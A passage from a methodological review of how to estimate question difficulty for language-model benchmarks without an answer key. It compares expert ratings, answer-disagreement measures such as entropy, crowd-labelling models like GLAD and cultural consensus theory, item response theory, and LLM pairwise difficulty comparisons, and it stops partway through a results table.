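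This doesn't show that comparing always works better than rating. Kolesnikova and colleagues found no earlier study that tested the two methods separately on the same measure of accuracy. In their experiment, which used language models instead of experts, comparing pairs was more accurate than simple ratings, but ratings were just as accurate once the models had examples of items with known difficulty. Models are also questionable substitutes for experts. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models agree with each other about difficulty more than they agree with students' results.

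Even a perfect ranking doesn't show where the threshold lies, unless somebody has worked out the answers to some anchor items.

Kolesnikova and colleagues describe a study in which the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after panellists saw how candidates had performed. The increase was for the same items whose results they had seen, so it doesn't show that they became better at judging other items.

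### Do labels made for people work for models?

Even a perfect estimate of difficulty for people might be a poor estimate for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a daily word puzzle. The researchers measured human difficulty directly from the results of 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The correlation between human difficulty and how often models missed a word was between 0.28 and 0.42.

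An expert's label is an imperfect guide to what people find hard, which is itself an imperfect guide to what models find hard. If experts' estimates correlate at 0.6 with human difficulty, and human difficulty correlates at 0.4 with model difficulty, we should expect the estimates to correlate at only about 0.24 with model difficulty. This assumes that the estimates are related to model difficulty only through human difficulty. An expert who has used the models a lot might do better.

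The Indian regulatory benchmark tests expert tiers more directly. If the labels matched how difficult the questions were for the models, accuracy should have fallen from easy to medium to hard. It did so for only three of the 12 models. Labels unrelated to difficulty would produce that order for about two of the 12 by chance, because three tiers can be ordered in six ways.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 83% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which compared the text of each answer with a reference and often rejected correct answers in a different format. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% overall by this method but 95% when a judge model graded the answers. The type of question predicted difficulty better than the number of steps did. On average, models scored 92% at spotting contradictions and 67% on numerical questions, and largely the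 same types were harder across models. The scoring probably affected these differences too, since most of the contradiction questions had the same answer, "no", and numerical answers are easy to write in different ways.

*AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and other language skills, had a similar result. The median model was right on 58% of the questions that people had labelled easy, 50% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. Qwen3-8B-Base got 73% of the hard questions right but only 50% of the medium ones.

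*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, an older study from 2024, had more encouraging results. It compared six human measures of difficulty, including grade level, expert ratings, reasoning steps and question length, with one based on how well smaller models predicted the answers. Llama 2 70B was less accurate on harder questions, whichever measure was used to define difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other, so a question that was hard by one measure was often not hard by another.

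These findings are compatible because a question can be hard for several separate reasons. A short question about an obscure fact and a long one about everyday arithmetic may both be harder than average, but a word count would identify only the second. An expert who uses a single measure will miss the other sources of difficulty. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes on problems with many steps, which could be why step counts predicted so little in the regulatory benchmark, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

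### Easy for people, harder for models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for questions that are easy for people but hard for models. One example is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. They kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted each of 315 questions with just pen and paper. They typically took a minute or two and were right 80% of the time.

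People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and best on questions about images (84%). The 18 models in the main test did the opposite, scoring 98% on the mathematical group and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest categories, though people found them easy.

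The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may exaggerate this contrast. An ordinary set would include many questions that are easy for both people and models and some that are hard for both, which would tend to make the correlation positive. The model scores also come from 136 questions that passed later checks, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Still, people's success was a poor guide to models' success on individual questions. Models were right 89% of the time on questions that all four people solved, and 93% of the time on those that three solved.

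Each of the 136 questions also had three close variants, designed to require the same skill and be equally difficult. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions had only 11 failed attempts in total. A vote would have chosen a wrong answer to the difficult variant unless the wrong answers were widely scattered. An expert who saw the four questions side by side would have had little reason to rate one as harder than the others.

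A model's success can also depend on how a tester presents a question. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples in the prompt. It measured how reliably one configuration showed which questions were hard for a model. This reliability ranged from 0.04 for the least stable model to 0.65 for the most stable, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between a fixed difficulty label and the results from one configuration can't exceed the square root of the reliability, so even an ideal label would reach at most 0.20 for the least stable model and 0.81 for the most stable.

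### What does an expert's confidence show?

A tester might instead ask experts to answer the questions and treat the ones they are unsure about as hard. This is risky because experts can judge the same case differently at different times. In one study, 102 radiologists assessed mammograms, then unknowingly reassessed some of them three to nine months later. They typically changed their decision on about one in five. In a similar experiment, 13 physicians changed about one in eight of their diagnoses from X-rays of the lower spine.

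When the group disagreed more about a case, each expert was less confident and more likely to decide differently the second time, even though nobody knew what the others had decided. In the mammogram study, this was true whether or not the majority was right. The spine study had similar results, but too few cases where the majority was wrong to be conclusive. Confidence and consistency therefore followed consensus, and indicated correctness only to the extent that the consensus was right.

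Confidence is still useful if most experts are usually right. When radiologists or physicians contradicted themselves, choosing the more confident of the two decisions gave better results overall than choosing one at random. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments with two-option questions. People were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people get right, but the reverse was true on questions that most people get wrong.

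### Can people recognise a question that most will get wrong?

To judge whether a set of models is above the threshold, an expert needs to predict how often the models will be right and, if there are more than two options, whether their mistakes will coincide. The label "hard" doesn't provide either prediction. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69% of the hardest regulatory questions correctly, so those questions were on the easy side of the threshold for that model.

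Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*, tested whether people can directly identify items that most people get wrong. Twenty students looked at pairs of drawings and decided which line was longer or which shape was larger. Koriat warned them that most people choose wrongly on some pairs, and asked them to identify those pairs. The students flagged 53% of the pairs that most people get wrong and 51% of the others, so they could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

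The students were good at predicting which answer most people would choose, but they couldn't tell when that answer would be wrong. Their predictions matched the correct answer on 79% of the pairs that most people get right and on only 19% of the pairs that most people get wrong. Students also failed to identify misleading general-knowledge questions.

People did better with problems where the quick, intuitive answer is wrong and careful thought leads to the right one. Experts may also be able to warn testers about such traps in questions for models. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. But 73% came from errors in visual perception, which people would have less reason to expect.

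People could also identify misleading general-knowledge questions when Koriat told them the correct answers. Similarly, a mathematician who works out that 119 is 7 times 17 can easily see why a panel might call the number prime. But the tester then has a label for that item and no longer needs the expert to guess how hard it is.

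## Can difficulty be read from the pattern of answers?

Since experts are poor at spotting questions that will mislead a group of models, a tester might look at how much the models' answers vary. Scattered answers are a good sign that a question is difficult for the models. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may all be right or may all have made the same mistake. Some statistical methods estimate ability and difficulty together from unlabelled answers, but the best-known ones assume that people guess when a question is hard, so they rate a question that misleads most people as easy.

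### Disagreement and entropy

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of evaluators who don't give the most common answer. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, define it in the same way for people and for groups of models. They point out that it ignores how the remaining votes are spread, and suggest entropy as an alternative. If p is the share of evaluators who give a certain answer, entropy is the sum of

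−p log₂ p

over all the answers. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when every answer gets an equal share, which with four options gives a value of 2.

Suppose ten models answer a question with four options. Six choose A and four choose B, so the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97. On another question, six choose A, two choose B, and C and D get one vote each. Both questions have a disagreement rate of 40%, but the second has a higher entropy, 1.57, because its minority is split among three options.

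The same formulas work for repeated samples from one model, where the disagreement rate measures poor self-consistency. For free-form answers, a variant called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. A tester can also skip the repeated sampling and read the probabilities a model assigns to the options in a single run. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) does this with 13 models on medical exam questions, computing the entropy of the probabilities and the margin between the two most likely options, neither of which requires an answer key.

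### Three kinds of item

The votes on 91 and 119 both split four to one, so they have the same disagreement rate (20%) and the same entropy (0.72). The table shows why this matters with an example of ten models and four options.

| Kind of item | Example of a vote | Disagreement rate | Entropy | Models that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared right answer | 9 right, 1 wrong | 10% | 0.47 | 90% |
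| Scattered answers | 3, 3, 2 and 2 votes | 70% | 1.97 | 20% or 30% |
| Shared wrong answer | 9 give the same wrong answer, 1 is right | 10% | 0.47 | 10% |

Both measures detect scattered answers, but neither can distinguish shared correct answers from shared wrong ones. Averaging over a whole task doesn't help. If 20% of the items have scattered answers and the rest have shared ones, the average entropy is the same whether the shared answers are all correct or mostly wrong.

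Scattered answers don't show that a vote is wrong, either. The right answer can win with only 40% of the vote if the mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, and the entropy is then 1.92, close to the maximum. High entropy is a sign that the result of a vote is fragile, but it doesn't show which side of the difficulty threshold the item is on.

Mickus and his co-authors compared several measures of difficulty using 29 models, on datasets where people judge the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence contradicts another. The measures often correlated, but those that took correctness into account tended to conflict with those that didn't. The measures also didn't always rise as disagreement among human annotators rose.

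### GLAD and the coin toss

A tester can learn more by looking at who gave each answer, because a vote from someone who is usually right should count for more. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed a method called GLAD that estimates the right answers, the ability of each labeller and the difficulty of each item at the same time. They designed it for paid online workers who sort images into two classes, but note that the labellers could equally be programs. The chance that labeller i is right on item j is

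1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ)).

Here α is the labeller's ability, which is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong. β is always positive, and the smaller it is, the harder the item. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, 73% when β is 0.5, and 55% when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, a competent labeller's chance of being right approaches 50% but never falls below it, so GLAD cannot represent an item that competent labellers usually get wrong.

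This has a simple consequence for the vote. If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "yes" is

β × (total ability of those who said yes − total ability of those who said no).

Because β is positive, it affects GLAD's confidence in an answer but not which answer it picks. If the five models that voted on 119 are equally able, GLAD will label the number prime whatever difficulty it assigns to the question. Its best explanation of the votes is that each model had an 80% chance of being right. The votes are 2.6 times as likely under that explanation as under the best alternative, in which the models tossed coins and four happened to get the same wrong result. With 50 models split 40 to 10, the ratio grows to more than 15,000, and GLAD would still rate the question as fairly easy. GLAD can pick the lone dissenter's answer on 119 only if that model's ability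 is greater than that of the other four combined.

GLAD improves on a simple vote when some labellers are much better than others. Whitehill and colleagues had 20 online workers decide whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and compared the results with the verdicts of two certified experts. The majority vote was wrong on 45 photographs and GLAD on 35. In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 11.2% for the majority vote and 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model, which treats all items as equally difficult. But even the worst labellers there were right 54% of the time on the hard images, so none of the images was misleading.

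These methods can fail abruptly when too many labellers are bad. In *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018) simulated labels for 3,196 chess positions and increased the share of labellers who were wrong more than 65% of the time. Once that share grew large enough, the accuracy of majority voting, GLAD, Dawid–Skene and two other methods dropped steeply.

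Their remedy is to have experts label a few items and score each labeller by

(p − q)(1 − E),

where p and q are the shares of those items that the labeller got right and wrong, and E is the entropy of p and q. Someone who is right 90% of the time scores 0.42, and someone who is right 10% of the time scores −0.42. The entropy is 0.47 for both, so the size of the score comes from the entropy and its sign comes from the expert labels.

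Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi measure items in a similar way, on a scale from 2 when everyone is right, through 1 for an even split, to 0 when everyone is wrong. Unlike GLAD's scale, theirs can represent misleading items. But when no expert has labelled an item, they have to use a weighted vote in place of the right answer.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists had faced the same problem earlier. A researcher who interviews people about an unfamiliar culture knows neither the right answers nor which informants know them. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed estimating both from how often the informants agree. This approach is known as cultural consensus theory. Two of them presented it to psychometricians in *Test theory without an answer key* (1988).

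Romney and colleagues assume that each informant knows the answer to a question with probability D and otherwise guesses. With two options, doubling the agreement rate of two informants and subtracting 1 gives the product of their Ds, as it did for two evaluators' edges earlier. They rule out negative values of D, which settles the sign. They also assume all the questions are equally difficult. Later versions include item difficulty and guessing biases, as in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014). But in the original theory, someone who doesn't know an answer guesses at random, so a question can't mislead anyone.

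Researchers can check the theory's assumption that all the informants draw on the same answer key. If they do, a single set of Ds should explain the whole table of pairwise agreement, apart from random variation, but not if the informants belong to two groups with different beliefs. Researchers compute the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each independent pattern accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and every informant's estimated D should be positive.

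Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, so the check succeeded comfortably. The estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with those based on the real answers, and the method gave the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was the false statement "Burton is the last name of the star of Spartacus," which most of the students thought was true (the star was Kirk Douglas). The researchers remark that "we can never guard against such errors completely."

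They also applied the method to only four of the students, two strong and two weak. It made three mistakes, all on questions where the students had split two against two. The method had given these answers a lower probability, so a researcher would have known to be careful with them. All 28 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 99% were right. The method could detect the disagreement that caused these errors, but not a mistake that most of the students shared.

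The eigenvalue check can't reveal such a mistake because it tests whether people share an answer key, not whether that key is correct. If every student had given the opposite answer to every question, the agreement table and its eigenvalues would be the same. A few shared errors among mostly right answers also have little effect on the eigenvalues.

This limitation matters less in anthropology than in testing. Romney and colleagues also studied how people in Guatemala classify diseases. They wanted to know what people believed, so a shared belief was correct by definition. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses the theory for a similar purpose, comparing language models with the consensus of survey respondents. A tester who wants to know whether models are right about diseases can't treat consensus as correct by definition.

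### Methods that need scored answers

The methods that exam boards use to measure difficulty start from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Item response theory is the standard family of such methods, and the Rasch model is its simplest member. With θ for a person's ability and b for an item's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A person with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 27% at difficulty 2, and 5% at difficulty 4. Difficulty in this model can lower a competent person's accuracy far below 50%, whereas in GLAD it moves everyone's accuracy towards 50%. One common extension adds a parameter for how sharply an item separates strong people from weak ones, and another adds a parameter for the chance of guessing correctly.

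In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fit these models without an answer key. They start from the majority vote and revise the answers repeatedly, as is usual when fitting the Dawid–Skene model, but they also estimate each item's difficulty.

In principle, the Rasch model can recover some right answers that GLAD would miss. Suppose four models that are right on 73% of average questions answer that 119 is prime, and a fifth that is right on 95% correctly answers that it isn't. GLAD gives each of the four an ability of 1 and the fifth an ability of 3, so the four together narrowly outweigh the fifth. If difficulties follow a standard bell curve, the Rasch model gives odds of almost three to one in favour of the fifth, because a hard question that only the strongest model can answer would explain these votes well.

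This works only if the tester already has good estimates of the models' abilities, which must come from other questions where the majority is mostly right. The strongest model must also avoid the mistake. Starting from the majority vote can also keep the procedure from finding the better explanation, because it first estimates the question's difficulty as if "prime" were correct.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, comparing its estimates with those from the same models fitted to the true labels. The method recovered annotators' abilities well on five of the six, but it recovered item difficulty less accurately and less consistently. Across the datasets, the majority vote was right on 70% to 99% of items, so all six tasks were easy. The researchers acknowledge that the method could reverse the answers if more than half the labels were wrong, but they consider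 such data uninformative.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, propose a different method for scored answers, inspired by Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It gives each question a difficulty score and each model a competence score. It then divides each question's difficulty equally among the models that solve it, and each model's competence equally among the questions it fails. These steps are repeated, with a small adjustment to make the scores settle. Models that solve hard questions end up with high competence, and questions that strong models fail end up with high difficulty.

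They applied EIP to 30 models and 35,550 questions. Its difficulty estimates matched the consensus of human judges 90% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% for three versions of item response theory. However, people's views of difficulty are an imperfect guide to what is hard for models. EIP also doesn't account for lucky guesses, which may matter when it rewards a weak model for solving hard multiple-choice questions. It ranked Qwen2-0.5B, with 20% accuracy, above a DeepSeek model with 30%, because Qwen2-0.5B had solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the DeepSeek model only 2.4%.

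Without a key, a tester could score the answers against the majority vote, but that would corrupt both kinds of score. On 119, the one model that is right would appear to be the only one that failed. EIP would divide the question's difficulty score among the four wrong models, when the right one should have received all of it. EIP also leaves out questions that every model solves, giving them the lowest difficulty, and questions that every model fails, giving them the highest. With the majority vote as the key, a question on which every model makes the same mistake would receive the lowest difficulty instead of the highest.

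### Does agreement predict which answers are right?

Test results for these measures depend on which kinds of item are included. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.44 between a model's semantic entropy on mathematics problems and how hard those problems were for other models. But this covered only problems the model had solved, which leaves out any it consistently got wrong. A tester without labels couldn't make that selection. The paper also gives examples of models that kept the same wrong answer through changes to a problem, and of models that were right but inconsistent.

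*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) instead removes the scattered answers, keeping only those to which a model assigned a probability of at least 95%, and tests whether self-consistency over ten samples can tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The test's score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Self-consistency scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, while the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities scored 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one word is almost certain, the remaining probability can hold some information about errors that repeated sampling misses.

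Methods based on consistency can do worse than chance when the only wrong answers in a test are ones the model keeps repeating. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova cite a study by Tan and colleagues in which this happened. This is unsurprising, since these errors are likely to be more consistent than ordinary right answers.

Difficult questions can also produce this reversal without such selection. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined small models on hard science questions. When agreement between a Llama model's samples was high, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than when agreement was low. For a Qwen model, the figure at high agreement was 52.5%. The cause of the failure is unknown.

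Reasoning before answering may turn some scattered mistakes into shared ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On open-ended questions, the models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers as they did with reasoning off. The harm to voting was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems where a vote could change the result. But it still leaves testers with less scatter from which to judge difficulty.

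A second model can expose errors that the first one repeats. Gorbett found that how improbable a second model rated an answer predicted correctness better than the first model's uncertainty did, on benchmarks of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics. However, the second model is unlikely to expose a mistake it shares, because it would also rate the wrong answer as probable.

### Agreement and robustness

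A right answer may also be fragile, meaning that the model fails once someone rewrites the question. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for a competition on mathematics problems. The organisers called a model's answer robust if its accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points under every kind of rewriting, and spurious if it fell by 25 points or more under at least one kind.

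One signal Ishraq and colleagues tried was how often a model gave the same answer to rewritten versions of a problem. Its AUC was 0.458, slightly worse than a coin toss, even though it required generating about 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. This may be because most of the labels depended on a different kind of change. The organisers had added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to report that no solution existed. A model can give the same answer to every paraphrase and still overlook the contradiction. The evidence is weak, because most of the team's tests had too few labelled cases to detect effects of the size they observed.

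To get more cases, the team made its own labels by following the organisers' procedure. One model rewrote the problems, and three others solved each new version. The team kept a version only if each solver's most common answer matched the original problem's known answer. It then labelled 507 problem-model pairs and compared a sample of these labels with the official ones.

The new labels failed all three conditions the team had set in advance. Between 74% and 88% of the rewritten problems passed the check, depending on the type of rewriting, which was short of the 90% target. Agreement with the official labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.20, below the required 0.4, and the estimated drops in accuracy correlated only weakly with the official ones (0.22). The last two figures come from 24 and 25 cases, so they are very uncertain.

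The models that checked the problems seem to have caused much of the shortfall in survivors. The team found 44 versions that failed only because one of the three models had no single most common answer. The procedure treated scattered answers as evidence that the rewriting was faulty, but they may have shown that the problem was hard for that model. None of the eight signals the team tested on these labels clearly beat chance, and the team couldn't tell whether the signals were useless or the labels too noisy.

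## Can difficulty be read from the question alone?

A tester can't tell from the pattern of answers whether a shared answer is right, so they might look at the questions instead. Language models can rank questions by difficulty before solving them, much as a student can skim an exam and tell which problems will take the most work. These rankings often match people's ideas of what is difficult. But they are much less useful for predicting which questions a model will get wrong, and a tester can't use them to find the point where the majority answer goes from right to wrong.

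### Similarity to familiar examples

Mishra and colleagues, who proposed scoring unlabelled items from 0 to 1, assumed that a model does well on items that resemble its training examples and worse on unfamiliar ones. To calculate the scores, they used BERT, an early language model, to measure how similar each test item was in meaning to each training example, and then averaged the similarities. They rated items with lower averages as harder, without using the items' correct answers.

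Mishra and colleagues tested this on film reviews that models had to classify as positive or negative. Ten models learned from long reviews on the website IMDB, then classified other IMDB reviews and a set of shorter reviews by experts. The newest models, which used the same transformer design as today's language models, made fewer errors on the more similar items in both sets. The older models showed this pattern in only one set or neither. The researchers acknowledge that similarity sometimes fails to predict errors.

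Their method is hard to apply to a modern language model, because the training data cover much of the internet and the developer usually keeps them secret. A question that looks familiar can also be hard. Kelly and colleagues found models that, when given an altered version of a well-known puzzle, answered the original instead. A similarity score would rate the altered puzzle as easy.

### Which of two problems is harder?

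Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, developed a method called LLM compare that needs only the text of the problems. A model reads two problems and decides which is more difficult, with an instruction not to solve them. After many such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank texts by quality, turns the verdicts into difficulty scores. If two problems have scores βᵢ and βⱼ, the chance that the model picks problem i as the harder one is

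e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

Ballon and colleagues ran the method with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 34 mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, they compared all 561 possible pairs. Doing the same for 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, would have taken almost 1.76 million comparisons, so they used a cheaper model to find out how many were enough and settled on 36 per problem. These 33,768 comparisons, less than 2% of the possible pairs, gave nearly the same ranking as 200 per problem. A set of 787 Cambridge reading questions needed 66 comparisons per question.

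They then checked how well the scores matched other measures of difficulty. The table shows some of the correlations.

| What the scores should match | Items | Correlation, o3 | Correlation, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels | 1,876 algebra problems | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Test takers' results | 787 reading questions | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Test takers' results | 34 entrance exam questions | 0.24 | 0.44 |
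| Whether a model got the problem wrong | 1,876 algebra problems | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The strongest result is the correlation of at least 0.80 with the Omni-Math labels, which Ballon and colleagues treat as human. Some of these labels came from experts' ratings of mathematics competitions. For competitions without such ratings, GPT-4o assigned the labels, using the experts' ratings as examples. So part of this result reflects agreement between one model and another.

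The last row is the most relevant for a tester who wants to know where models fail. Even a perfect measure of difficulty couldn't reach a correlation of 1 there, because each result is either right or wrong. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation for o3 is about 0.67, and the measured correlation was 0.24. Under some simplifying assumptions, a correlation of 0.24 means that a problem o3 got wrong would have a higher difficulty score than one it got right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

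LLM compare is much better at separating extremes. Ballon and colleagues mixed 50 problems from the easiest tier of Omni-Math with 50 from the hardest and scored them together. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 2.56 times the typical spread within the groups for o3 and 3.06 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a measure called Cohen's d), so the groups overlapped little. But the problems the models got wrong did not always have the highest scores.

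In another test, they reversed up to 10% of the verdicts at random. The new scores still correlated with the original ones at more than 0.94, while the same amount of noise did more damage to direct ratings and right-or-wrong results. Random mistakes largely cancel out when each score depends on dozens of comparisons, but consistent mistakes do not. If a model always judges the longer problem to be harder, more comparisons will repeat the mistake, and a second model with the same bias will agree. The close match between the scores from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore doesn't show that either set is right.

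### Problems that nobody can solve

Ballon and colleagues designed LLM compare for problems that neither people nor models can currently solve. They classify measures of difficulty by three properties to explain why other measures don't work on such problems.

| Property | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| How someone obtains the measure | From people or models, who either attempt the items or judge them |
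| What form it takes | Discrete or continuous, and fixed or updated when new items arrive |
| What it depends on | Known answers or none, and one particular model or any model |

One measure of difficulty, the share of students who pass an item, comes from people's attempts and depends on known answers. It can't rank problems that everyone fails. LLM compare relies on models' judgements, needs no answers, gives continuous scores, and updates them when new problems arrive. Its scores were similar for both models. Ballon and colleagues conclude that it is the only measure currently suited to unsolvable problems.

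A tester could, it seems, use either comparisons or direct ratings to judge the difficulty of an unsolved problem. The study that tested LLM compare also had models rate each problem from 1 to 10, again without solving it. On the algebra problems, these ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with the scores from LLM compare, though comparisons give finer distinctions and tolerate more noise.

The method can also score unsolved problems, but those scores may not be accurate. Ballon and colleagues tested it only on problems with known answers, and these were easy for the models, which could solve most of them. On the algebra problems, o3 was right 83.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5%, and leading models do even better on the other two sets. The researchers mention this as a limitation, but argue that it underlines the value of a method that doesn't need results from people or models.

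Judging difficulty from the question alone probably works less well on harder problems. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A model today would call it hard because it is famous, but it wouldn't have that clue for a new problem of the same kind. One way to test this would be to have a weak model compare the difficulty of problems that it can't solve but a stronger model can, and then check its ranking against the stronger model's results.

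### The missing zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why even a perfect ranking can't locate the difficulty threshold. Suppose we add the same number c to every difficulty score. The predicted chance that problem i looks harder than problem j becomes

e^(βᵢ + c) / (e^(βᵢ + c) + e^(βⱼ + c)).

The factor e^c appears in every term and cancels, so the prediction does not change. Comparisons therefore determine the gaps between the scores but not the scores themselves.

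Suppose comparisons between five yes/no questions give them difficulty scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The majority of a panel of models might be right on all five, on the first three, or on none. The comparisons could be identical in all three cases because they don't involve the panel's accuracy. A score of zero means only that a question is about as hard as the average question in the set. That question would be easy for any current model if the set were primary school sums, but it might be impossible if the set were open research problems.

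Such scores need a zero point. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that ranks translation systems with the Bradley–Terry model, sets it at the average strength of the systems it compares. It compares each new system with the same 20 reference systems, which keeps scores comparable over time. But the scores are still only relative. If all 20 reference systems translated badly, a bad system could get a respectable score. To locate the threshold, the tester needs anchor items, and even then the threshold would be imprecise if scores are as weakly related to models' errors as they were on the algebra problems.

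A large gap between two problems' scores means that the model consistently picks one as harder. Solvers may not fail that problem much more often. For example, a model might always say that 14 + 15 is harder than 2 + 3, which would put their scores far apart, yet any current model can solve both. Ballon and colleagues note that the spread of the scores depends on how many comparisons they ran. The entrance exam scores ranged from roughly −7 to 3.5 and most of the algebra scores from −0.8 to 0.4, so a gap of one point doesn't mean the same thing in both sets.

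A ranking without a zero point is still useful for choosing questions. *FrontierFinance* (2026) used one to score 4,212 finance queries. Three models compared queries in pairs and judged which was harder, and the final scores gave close calls less weight than clear ones. The prompt defined difficulty as the effort an analyst would need to give a complete answer, and the models were instructed not to assume that a long query was hard. Such a ranking can help a benchmark designer include queries that need different amounts of work, but it doesn't show which queries a group of models would get wrong.

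### Asking for a rating

A model asked to rate difficulty directly may not use the word "hard" consistently, even though such a rating seems to avoid the missing zero point. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o sort 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode into easy, medium and hard. It matched the site's labels only 37.75% of the time. Giving every problem the most common label would have matched more of them, because only 385 problems were hard, so either easy or medium must have applied to at least 39% of the set. GPT-4o called 83% of the hard problems easy. It also wrote 385 new problems that were meant to be hard, and later rated all but one of them medium.

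Tabib and Deedar also trained a simpler model on features of the problems, and it was right 86% of the time. The comparison with GPT-4o unfairly favours the simpler model. They removed numerical details, such as the largest input a program must handle, from GPT-4o's prompts but gave them to the simpler model, along with each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass. The simpler model was also trained on labelled examples. The acceptance rate was one of its most useful features, but it comes from marked solutions, which a tester without an answer key wouldn't have.

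Newer models don't always rate difficulty better than older ones. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 21 models rated exam questions after seeing the correct answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with students' results. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The ratings also clustered towards the easy end of the scale. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had a similar result on a reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, and all the language models struggled to identify the hard questions. Models may be poor at recognising what others find hard when they find nearly everything easy themselves.

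Stronger models can do better on other material. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* compared models' difficulty estimates with candidates' results on two medical licensing exams. Among smaller open-weight models, comparing pairs of questions worked better than rating them one at a time. The best systems combined these comparisons with other signals and learned from questions of known difficulty, reaching correlations of 0.447 and 0.494. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well (0.443 and 0.488) just by rating each question once. These correlations are moderate, perhaps partly because writers of these exams follow rules against long-winded wording and misleading details, which removes many visible signs of difficulty.

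These studies measure difficulty for people. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested whether 38 models could identify which of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems were hard for them. Each model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, in a conversation separate from its attempts. The table groups the ratings and shows how the same models did when they attempted the problems ten times.

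| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy | Cases where the model failed all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

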